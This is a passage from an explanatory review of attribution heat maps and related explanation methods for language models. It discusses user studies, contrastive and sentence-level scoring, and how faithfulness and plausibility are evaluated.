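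The participants were 63 undergraduate and graduate students. Each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
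| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

People worked about a quarter faster with highlights, but they accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without highlights. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that highlights helped people judge correct answers. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across two groups of about equal size, accuracy fell by about 2.6 standard errors on wrong answers and rose by only about 0.9 on correct ones.

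These percentages imply that highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, people with highlights would wrongly reject about 140 correct answers instead of 191, but would accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28. They would also save about four hours. Accepting more wrong answers in exchange for these gains may be reasonable for homework help but not for a pharmacist checking doses.

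One possible explanation is that a highlight shows where a number came from but not whether the model used it correctly. An answer can copy every quantity from the question, with matching colours, and then subtract where it should have added, yet the colours may make it look as if it had been checked. A third group of participants, shown highlights on random phrases, would show whether people respond to the links between question and answer or just to the colour.

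Written explanations can have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of people answering factual questions with a language model's help, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Adding sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, and inconsistencies in the explanations also reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Both give readers a reason to doubt a wrong answer, which highlights may not do if they only show where the facts came from.

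In two recent studies, people with technical training gave their opinions of attribution displays. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a tool with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them beginners or intermediate users of language models. One page showed a heat map of prompt words against answer words, with an explanation written by a second model. Participants gave this page the lowest median rating for ease of use in the study, 3 out of 5, and called static heat maps confusing.

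Yet beginners averaged 95 per cent on the comprehension questions across the tool's three pages, and experts averaged 100 per cent. These scores don't show that the heat map helped, because the students also had the written explanations and often relied on the person running the session for context. No group answered the same questions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any of this contributed.

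The other study, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), surveyed 37 software engineers and researchers about highlights on program code and its descriptions. The highlights covered phrases or blocks of code rather than single words. Participants rated whether the darkest parts were the most important to the output. This measures plausibility, because they couldn't see what had influenced the model, but the paper treats their agreement as evidence of faithfulness. Participants also rated whether the highlights would help them accept, modify or reject the output. These ratings are useful, but the film-review results are a reason not to treat them as a measure of better decisions.

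There is good evidence that the scores can point to places in a prompt that are useful for debugging. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to move a model away from a wrong output token. The paper suggests that developers use heat maps to find and rewrite the parts of a prompt that cause errors, as in the earlier quiche recommendation example. But the masking result only shows how the model responds. To show that developers benefit, an experiment would have to give them faulty prompts with and without heat maps and measure how many they repair and how long it takes.

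### From short texts to long answers

The reading experiments with English reviews used sentences of at most 11 tokens. Some of their findings probably carry over to long prompts, since a long word still covers a larger coloured area than a short one. Other problems could get worse. Several participants judged colours relative to the darkest word in view, and if software scales the colours to the highest score in a 1,000-token prompt, one very influential word can make everything else pale. Participants also treated very pale words as uncoloured, so readers may miss evidence that is spread across many tokens.

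The prediction results are harder to apply to long answers. A student who guesses a film review's label has only two choices, but nobody can predict a 500-word answer word for word. In a simulation test for long answers, researchers could instead pick one claim from the answer, edit the prompt, and ask the student whether the claim will still appear. They would have to generate several new answers to each edited prompt and balance the test so that half of the claims still appear.

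Such a test would also need many more responses. Hase and Bansal had 190 for LIME on film reviews, which gave a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 2,000 responses for each method.

With a long answer, the reader also has to choose which sentence to have explained, a step that the classification studies didn't include. Someone who asks only about sentences that look suspicious may never see the explanation of a confidently stated mistake. The *HoT* experiment is the closest to normal use because its answers contained several steps of reasoning, but people could still check each answer within two minutes.

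### Whether a better display would solve the problem

Schuff and colleagues tested whether the problems in these experiments came mostly from the coloured text and would disappear with a clearer display. The 60 people who saw integrated-gradients scores each rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars above the words, and 50 with corrected colours. To correct the colours, they used ratings from the first experiment to predict which words people would overestimate or underestimate, then made those words paler or darker.

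The bars removed the effect of word length, which suggests that the effect came from the size of the coloured area. A belief that long words matter more would have affected how people read the bars too. The corrected colours removed the upward drift in ratings during the experiment, but replaced one word-length distortion with another. They also raised ratings overall by 1.11 on the underlying scale, while the bars lowered them by 0.60. Neither display removed most of the other distortions, including the tendency to judge a score by its rank within the sentence.

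Bars are therefore an easy improvement where there is room for them. Printing the scores as well would give readers a fixed reference point. But clear numbers may not be enough for understanding. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment saw LIME's weights as numbers, along with their sum and the model's predicted output, and still showed no definite improvement on film reviews.

A better display also can't add information that the scores lack. If occlusion scores the redundant words "awful" and "dreadful" at zero, accurate bars will show zero for both. In the earlier example of the miscopied notice period, a clear heat map would still highlight the right clause, and readers could interpret the scores correctly yet trust the wrong answer. A label could warn that the colours show which words influenced the answer, not whether it is correct. An experiment like the one in *HoT* could test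 whether people then accept fewer wrong answers.

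## What people ask of an explanation, and explaining by phrases, sentences or concepts

An explanation can highlight the words a person would mark, in colours the reader interprets correctly, and still not answer the reader's question. People usually explain a decision in sentences that connect a few facts to the outcome, while a word-level explanation is a list of words with numbers. This difference in form is a third way the scores may not match how people reason. Researchers have tried to reduce it by explaining why a model chose one answer over another, and by scoring phrases, sentences or selected content words.

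### Why this answer and not another

Miller (2017) reviewed social science research on how people explain things in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and drew four main conclusions. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. People explain an event by selecting a few of its causes, often in a biased way. Explanations are social, since one person gives them to another. Causes matter more to people than probabilities do.

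Philosophers call the outcome that needs explaining the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. People often leave the foil unsaid, so "Why did you take the train?" may mean "instead of driving" or "instead of staying at home", and the two questions have different answers. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer, because the answer needs to give only the causes that differ between the two cases.

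*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a list of weighted words omits. GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who loves steak, prefers it well done and doesn't want to eat raw meat. It correctly answered "no". A person might explain that the restaurant serves only steak tartare, which is raw, and this customer won't eat raw meat.

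Suppose a heat map gives high scores to "only", "tartare", "don't" and "raw". The list doesn't show which words favoured "no" over "yes", which just made the model give a one-word reply, or what "don't" applies to. The same four words could come from a prompt about a customer who doesn't eat meat unless it is raw, and the restaurant would suit that customer.

The list also leaves out that steak tartare is raw, the fact that connects the two descriptions. This fact isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's training. Attribution scores apply only to the input text, so even accurate scores can't represent this step.

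### Scoring the difference between two answers

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, add the missing alternative by changing the target. Let $q_t$ be the model's raw output score for the token it chose and $q_f$ its score for the foil. The model converts raw scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a total over the whole vocabulary. That total is the same for both tokens and cancels in the difference:

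$$q_t - q_f = \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

Any of the usual methods can then explain this difference. Contrastive gradient times input is

$$a_i^* = \frac{\partial (q_t - q_f)}{\partial e_i} \cdot e_i$$

and takes one backward pass, as the ordinary version does. Contrastive occlusion takes the score of a word for the chosen token and subtracts its score for the foil. The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries of the gradient of $q_t - q_f$, so it has no sign.

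Here is contrastive occlusion for the restaurant, with invented probabilities.

| Deleted text | Probability of "no" | Probability of "yes" | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.08 | | | |
| "tartare" | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.10 | −2.14 | 3.24 |
| The instruction to answer "yes" or "no" | 0.09 | 0.008 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

Without the instruction, the model would probably start a longer reply, so both one-word answers become ten times less probable. The instruction therefore scores higher than "tartare" in an ordinary explanation of "no". In the contrastive explanation it scores zero, because it doesn't favour one answer over the other.

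In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive method highlights "dog" to explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" to explain why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking".

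Yin and Neubig also tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" incorrect. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked such deciding words higher than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. These results are evidence about plausibility, because grammar determines which word should matter but a model might use another cue. The test also suits contrastive methods, because an ordinary explanation of "themselves" has to account for much more than the choice between two pronouns.

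Yin and Neubig also ran a simulation test. Participants saw a prompt, two possible next tokens and, in most conditions, a heat map, and guessed which token GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They compared no explanation with ordinary and contrastive versions of gradient times input and occlusion. The test used 20 pairs of easily confused words, half from the grammar test and half from pairs that GPT-2 often mixed up in Wikipedia text. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations significantly improved people's predictions.

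Unlike Hase and Bansal in their forward tests, Yin and Neubig showed participants the explanation of the output they had to guess. They considered this less of a problem for heat maps, which don't name the output. But swapping the chosen token and the foil reverses the sign of every contrastive score. If "teenagers" has the colour for positive influence, the model probably chose "themselves", and if it has the opposite colour, "herself". The result therefore shows that people can read a contrastive heat map, but not that they learn how the model will behave on new sentences.

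For longer answers, one can explain the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete replies. The replies should differ only in the part the reader is asking about. If one says "I recommend it" and the other "Sadly, this place would not suit you", the scores will partly explain the choice of the word "Sadly". The explanation also depends on which alternative reply the reader chooses for comparison. Sequence Salience, the debugging tool described earlier, lets users enter an alternative reply and see which parts of the prompt would support it. Tenney and colleagues suggest using this to find instructions to strengthen.

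Contrastive scores handle the missing alternative fairly well when the reader has one in mind. But each score still applies to a single word, so the scores don't show what "don't" applies to or that tartare is raw.

### Scoring sentences and phrases

Scoring whole sentences keeps a word like "don't" together with the words it applies to. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score sentences because, they argue, a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought, while a single token is ambiguous.

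Larger units also reduce the number of model runs. A 1,000-token prompt made of 25-token sentences has 40 sentences, so occlusion takes 40 deletions instead of 1,000. At the earlier estimate of one second per forward pass, the time falls from 17 minutes to 40 seconds. ContextCite scores sentences for much the same reason.

Sequence Salience computes a gradient score for every token and adds up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph. This grouping makes the result easier to read but doesn't save any runs, because the gradients already take just one backward pass. Occlusion can save runs by deleting a sentence as a unit, which takes one run instead of 25.

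Deleting a whole sentence can also give a different score from adding up the scores of its phrases. The restaurant's customer prefers steak well done and doesn't want raw meat, and either phrase is probably enough for the model to infer that tartare won't suit. Deleting one phrase at a time may therefore give both a score near zero, so their sum is near zero too. Deleting the whole sentence removes both phrases and reveals their joint influence. This avoids the redundancy problem within a sentence, but not when two sentences state the same fact.

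Adding up scores also favours long segments, at least with gradient norms, which are never negative. A sentence of 40 unimportant tokens that score 0.1 each has a total of 4.0. A five-token sentence in which one token scores 2.0 and the others 0.1 has a total of 2.4, so the long sentence looks more important. Averaging reverses the order, giving 0.10 for the long sentence and 0.48 for the short one, but it can understate a long sentence that contains an important token. If one of the 40 tokens also scored 2.0, the long sentence's average would still be only 0.15.

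Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments will look more important than they should, given their scores, in addition to the bias towards long words described in the previous section. They judged from a few case studies that this was not a major problem, because stopwords and punctuation scored low and the important segments were still easy to spot. In one of those studies, a developer removed some calculation notes from an arithmetic prompt. The heat map then highlighted mainly the right numbers, but the model still computed the wrong result.

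MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, scores sentences first and then splits only the important ones. For summaries, it divides up to three high-scoring sentences into phrases of at most ten words, using a grammatical analysis of each sentence. For question answering, it splits the top sentence into words. The final heat map shows phrases or words where the scores are high and whole sentences elsewhere.

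With plain occlusion, the 1,000-token prompt would take 40 runs for the sentences and 75 more for the tokens in the top three, or 115 in total. MExGen's preferred algorithm, C-LIME, needs more because it uses ten altered prompts for each piece. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but removes at most three pieces at a time. The 40 sentences would take 400 runs. If the top three split into nine phrases, the second round would have 46 pieces (37 sentences and nine phrases) and take another 460 runs. The total of 860 is almost as many as token-by-token occlusion needs, so testing pieces in combination uses up most of the runs saved by starting with sentences. Applied to all 1,000 tokens, C-LIME would take 10,000 runs.

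MExGen's other main algorithm, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing a piece together with up to two neighbours, each no more than two places away. In the restaurant prompt, the sentence about tartare and the sentence about raw meat are three places apart. L-SHAP therefore never removes one when it scores the other, so neither score can reflect their joint influence on the answer.

An automated test compared these algorithms with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP software. PartitionSHAP groups neighbouring tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. The test removed the highest-ranked pieces until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone, then measured how far the output moved from the original. Higher values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

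| Texts and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Occlusion of the same pieces | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

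For DistilBart, plain occlusion of MExGen's pieces scores more than three points higher than PartitionSHAP, and C-LIME adds less than one point more, so much of the gain on that model may come from how MExGen divides the text. For the larger Flan-UL2, occlusion scores lower than PartitionSHAP, so the algorithm seems to matter more. All three models are small or old by current standards.

### The word inside the sentence

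Sentence scores can fail to show which word decides an answer. Suppose a prompt contains "The lease does not renew automatically", the user asks whether it renews automatically, and two models answer "No". One model bases its answer on the word "not", while the other answers "No" whenever a prompt mentions a lease and automatic renewal. The following probabilities of the answer "No" are invented.

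| | Model that uses "not" | Model that ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Without the word "not" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Score of the sentence | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Score of "not" | 2.94 | 0.00 |

The two sentence-level heat maps are identical. A reader who sees the sentence highlighted will see the "not" in it and probably assume that the model took it into account. Only the word score shows that the second model would give the wrong answer about a lease that does renew.

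In the first model, the score of "not" is more than four times that of the whole sentence, because deleting "not" reverses the information the model gets, while deleting the sentence only removes it. MExGen, which splits the top sentences, would find "not" here if the sentence ranked high enough. In a long prompt, a sentence with a score of 0.64 might rank too low, and MExGen would then never test "not" by itself.

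Opposing evidence within a sentence can also cancel out when the whole sentence gets one score. The restaurant customer, for example, says in one sentence that they love steak, which favours "yes", and that they don't want raw meat, which favours "no".

The choice of segments can even change the score of a segment that stays the same. Suppose three sentences, A, B and C, state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for the answer. Each has a Shapley value of ⅓. Merging A and B into one segment gives that segment a value of ½ and raises C's value from ⅓ to ½.

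CafGa lets the user decide how to segment the text. It starts from words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can separate any phrase from the rest. CafGa then estimates a Shapley value for each segment with KernelSHAP. In the restaurant example, a sentence-level explanation gave the highest scores to the sentences about tartare and raw meat. The user, a developer, wanted to know whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish, and so separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which also scored high.

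CafGa measures an explanation's fidelity with a deletion test, and the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the change. Smaller segments would be expected to produce part of this rise, because CafGa plots the change in the model's answer against the share of words removed. The tartare sentence has 23 words, while the phrase "specialize in steak tartare" has four. If deleting either one changes the answer equally, the phrase gets the better fidelity score. A user who can see the score may also keep adjusting the segments until the heat map shows the reason they expected.

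Boyle and colleagues conclude from the example that the model followed the correct reasoning. The scores are consistent with this but don't show how the model combined the phrases. A better test would change the facts and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the restaurant also served well-done steak, the answer should change to "yes". If the restaurant served another raw beef dish instead of tartare, the answer should stay "no".

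### Explaining what the answer means

An explanation can also move closer to human reasons if its target depends on the answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. CafGa lets the user define a yes-or-no test, such as whether the reply contains "no" or whether it implies a given statement. For tests like the first, CafGa generates ten replies to each altered prompt and uses the share that pass as the target. Testing all 128 combinations of the seven sentences in the restaurant prompt would therefore take 1,280 replies. With ten replies per combination, the measured share can easily be off by 15 percentage points when the true share is near one half.

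MExGen compares the new answer with the original using one of several text measures. These include the two described in the section on cost, the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and the probability that a separate summarisation model assigns to the original answer when given the new one. In the tests on DistilBart, BERTScore gave the ranking closest to that from the model's own log-probabilities. Log-probabilities did well whichever measure the evaluation used, so *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* recommends them where they are available.

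*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) changes both the target and the units of explanation. Its method, ConceptX, scores only content words that have many links in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between words. Each "concept" is therefore a single word, so the method scores fewer words but doesn't group them into larger units.

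ConceptX estimates each word's importance by testing random combinations of content words. It removes the words outside a combination or replaces them, either with neutral alternatives suggested by GPT-4o mini or with antonyms. Replacement keeps the prompt grammatical. For a combination $S$, the target is

$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{Emb}(f(S)),\, \text{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's new reply, Emb turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $t$ is the text to compare with. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. The comparison text can be the original reply, a reference reply or a single word such as "woman", which lets the user ask about one aspect of the reply.

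Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions likely to produce stereotyped answers, each followed by "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases on all three models. TokenSHAP, a Shapley method that scores every token, did so in under 10 per cent. In the abstract, they describe ConceptX as better aligned with humans, but they did not have people judge the explanations.

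Part of that difference comes from the shorter list of candidates. If a 15-word prompt has five content words, ranking only those words at random puts the gender word in the top two 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when all the words are ranked at random. The test also works only if the gender word influenced the reply. Amara and colleagues treat a low rank from TokenSHAP as a failure of the method, but a low rank from ConceptX on GPT-4o mini as a sign that the model is less biased. A low rank can mean either, and to tell which, one would have to measure how much each reply changes when only the gender word changes.

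Methods that leave out function words can miss "not", "no" or "without" when those words matter. In a test on film reviews, each method picked one word to remove, and a separate classifier measured the change in sentiment. With explanations of Gemma 3 4B, removing TokenSHAP's word changed the sentiment probability by an average of 0.333, against 0.297 for the best version of ConceptX and 0.132 for a random word. With Mistral 7B, ConceptX did slightly better than TokenSHAP, at 0.253 against 0.236. Amara and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to that model's reliance on function words, and list missed negations as a limitation. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the decisive word gave 0.417 in both cases. However, the test measures how much sentiment a word carries for the separate classifier, not how much Gemma or Mistral relied on it.

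ConceptX's scores were useful for choosing which words to remove from a prompt, whether or not they would help a person understand the model. In a test on 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers from Mistral 7B, removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.3 to 24.2 per cent. Removing the word that TokenSHAP ranked highest reduced it to 31.2 per cent, and removing a random word reduced it to 38.3 per cent. Adding a reminder to behave safely worked slightly better than any of these, reducing it to 22.3 per cent.

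### Scores from a trained surrogate

Rezaee and colleagues avoid altering the prompt at all once they have trained their method, published in August 2026. They first collect many prompts and replies from the model they want to explain. A small network then learns to assign low "energy" to prompt and reply sentences that belong together and high energy to mismatched ones. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that go with a chosen reply sentence. If $x_S$ is the selected part of the prompt, $x_{\text{rest}}$ the remainder and $y_T$ the chosen sentence, training minimises

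$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $m$ holds the selection weights. The selected sentences should fit the reply well, the remainder should fit it badly, and the last term keeps the selection short.

Training Rezaee and colleagues' method takes 20,000 queries to the explained model, and each explanation afterwards takes none. They calculate that it saves queries after 20 prompts compared with LIME, which they run at 1,000 queries per prompt. But their prompts average about 15 sentences, so sentence-level occlusion would take only about 16 queries per prompt. Compared with occlusion, their method would save queries only after about 1,250 prompts.

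The method is observational, as Rezaee and colleagues state. It learns which prompt sentences usually accompany which reply sentences, but doesn't test whether removing a sentence would change a particular reply. Suppose a prompt says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the reply repeats this. The surrogate will probably select that sentence, even if the model had learned the fact in training and would have written the same reply without the sentence. An optional training step queries the model with shortened prompts, but the explanation of a new prompt still relies on learned associations.

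Rezaee and colleagues did test real deletions on biographies written from lists of facts. They had the model write again from only the selected sentences, and then from only the remaining ones. They measured how well each new text implied the original sentence and subtracted the second score from the first, so a larger difference is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
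| LIME with altered prompts | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate does much better than chance and comes close to LIME. The paper says it also beats the models' own explanations, but this is true only for Llama, not for Gemma. On another measure, the log-probability of the original sentence, simple matching of wording had a gap of 0.725 for both models, while the surrogate had gaps of 0.124 and 0.204. A text search may be good enough for biographies that restate the supplied facts.

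To check plausibility, Rezaee and colleagues compared the selected sentences with those chosen by other language models, not by people. The disagreements can be hard to judge. One prompt asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ended with "Explain like I'm five". For a sentence in the reply that used a box of cookies as an example, the surrogate gave 0.82 to the final instruction and 0.18 to the question, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.70 to the question and nothing to the instruction. The question determined the topic and the instruction probably determined the style, so the right answer depends on whether the reader is asking about topic or style.

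### What people preferred and what they understood

Two of these projects asked people to compare explanations. In the MExGen study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company saw news articles, DistilBart's summaries of them, and highlighted explanations. They said which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

Significantly more participants thought C-LIME was faithful than thought L-SHAP was (p = 0.011), but the difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP was not significant (p = 0.57). The automated results for the same model and collection of articles show the opposite pattern, with C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7 and PartitionSHAP well behind at 10.7. Participants also thought explanations based on BERTScore were more faithful than those based on log-probabilities (54.5 to 35.2 per cent with C-LIME), although log-probabilities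 come from the explained model itself. The comparison is rough because the survey used only ten articles. Still, it suggests that even practitioners can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, and according to the paper, the study measured perception.

The study also asked people to choose between explanations that split the top sentences into phrases and explanations by whole sentences. They chose phrases 56.2 per cent of the time and whole sentences 43.8 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the extra detail had no clear benefit even in preference. The 2025 version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* adds self-explanations as a baseline and reports that MExGen was more faithful than those too.

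In the first stage of the CafGa study, ten people created explanations by choosing their own segments. The six with machine-learning experience rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, and the four novices rated it 3.0. Both groups thought it helped them understand the model, with ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

Four experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones for the same texts and chose the most helpful.

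| Task | Human-chosen segments | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions combining several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Understanding long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The percentages are consistent with 23, 10 and 3 choices out of 36. Random choice among three options would give each about a third, so these judges probably do prefer human-chosen segments. Four people are too few to show how common that preference is. People are also likely to prefer boundaries that another person drew, and the automatic methods sometimes cut the text into odd fragments. Better boundaries make an explanation easier to read, even if readers learn nothing more about the model from them.

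Neither study asked participants to predict what the model would do, and the earlier film-review experiment showed that people can rate an explanation highly without predicting any better. A direct test of unit size would show the same influences to different groups, by word for one, by phrase for another and by sentence for a third, then ask everyone to predict whether an edit changes the answer. Some edits should remove a whole sentence and others only a word such as "not", because sentence scores may help people with the first kind and mislead them about the second.

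### How much of the mismatch larger units remove

Larger units make an explanation easier to follow and help someone who wants to find the passage behind an answer. A highlighted sentence states a fact, keeps each negation with the words it applies to, and fits directly into a reason that a person would give. Showing two or three sentences is also closer to how people select causes than colouring 1,000 tokens is.

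The units are still quotations from the prompt, but a person would also explain how the facts lead to the conclusion. Highlighting the sentences about tartare and raw meat leaves the reader to supply the fact that tartare is raw. Most readers can do that when the answer is about a restaurant, but in a medical or legal answer, the unstated step may be one the reader doesn't know or the model got wrong.

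That step has to come from a written explanation, which may be wrong about the model but can be specific enough to test. "No, because the only dish is raw" implies that the answer would be "yes" if the restaurant also served well-done steak. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls such explanations contrastive, because they describe a change to the input that would have led to the other outcome. One can make that change and run the model again. If the answer stays "no", the written reason is wrong or incomplete, even if it sounds sensible and matches the highlighted sentences.
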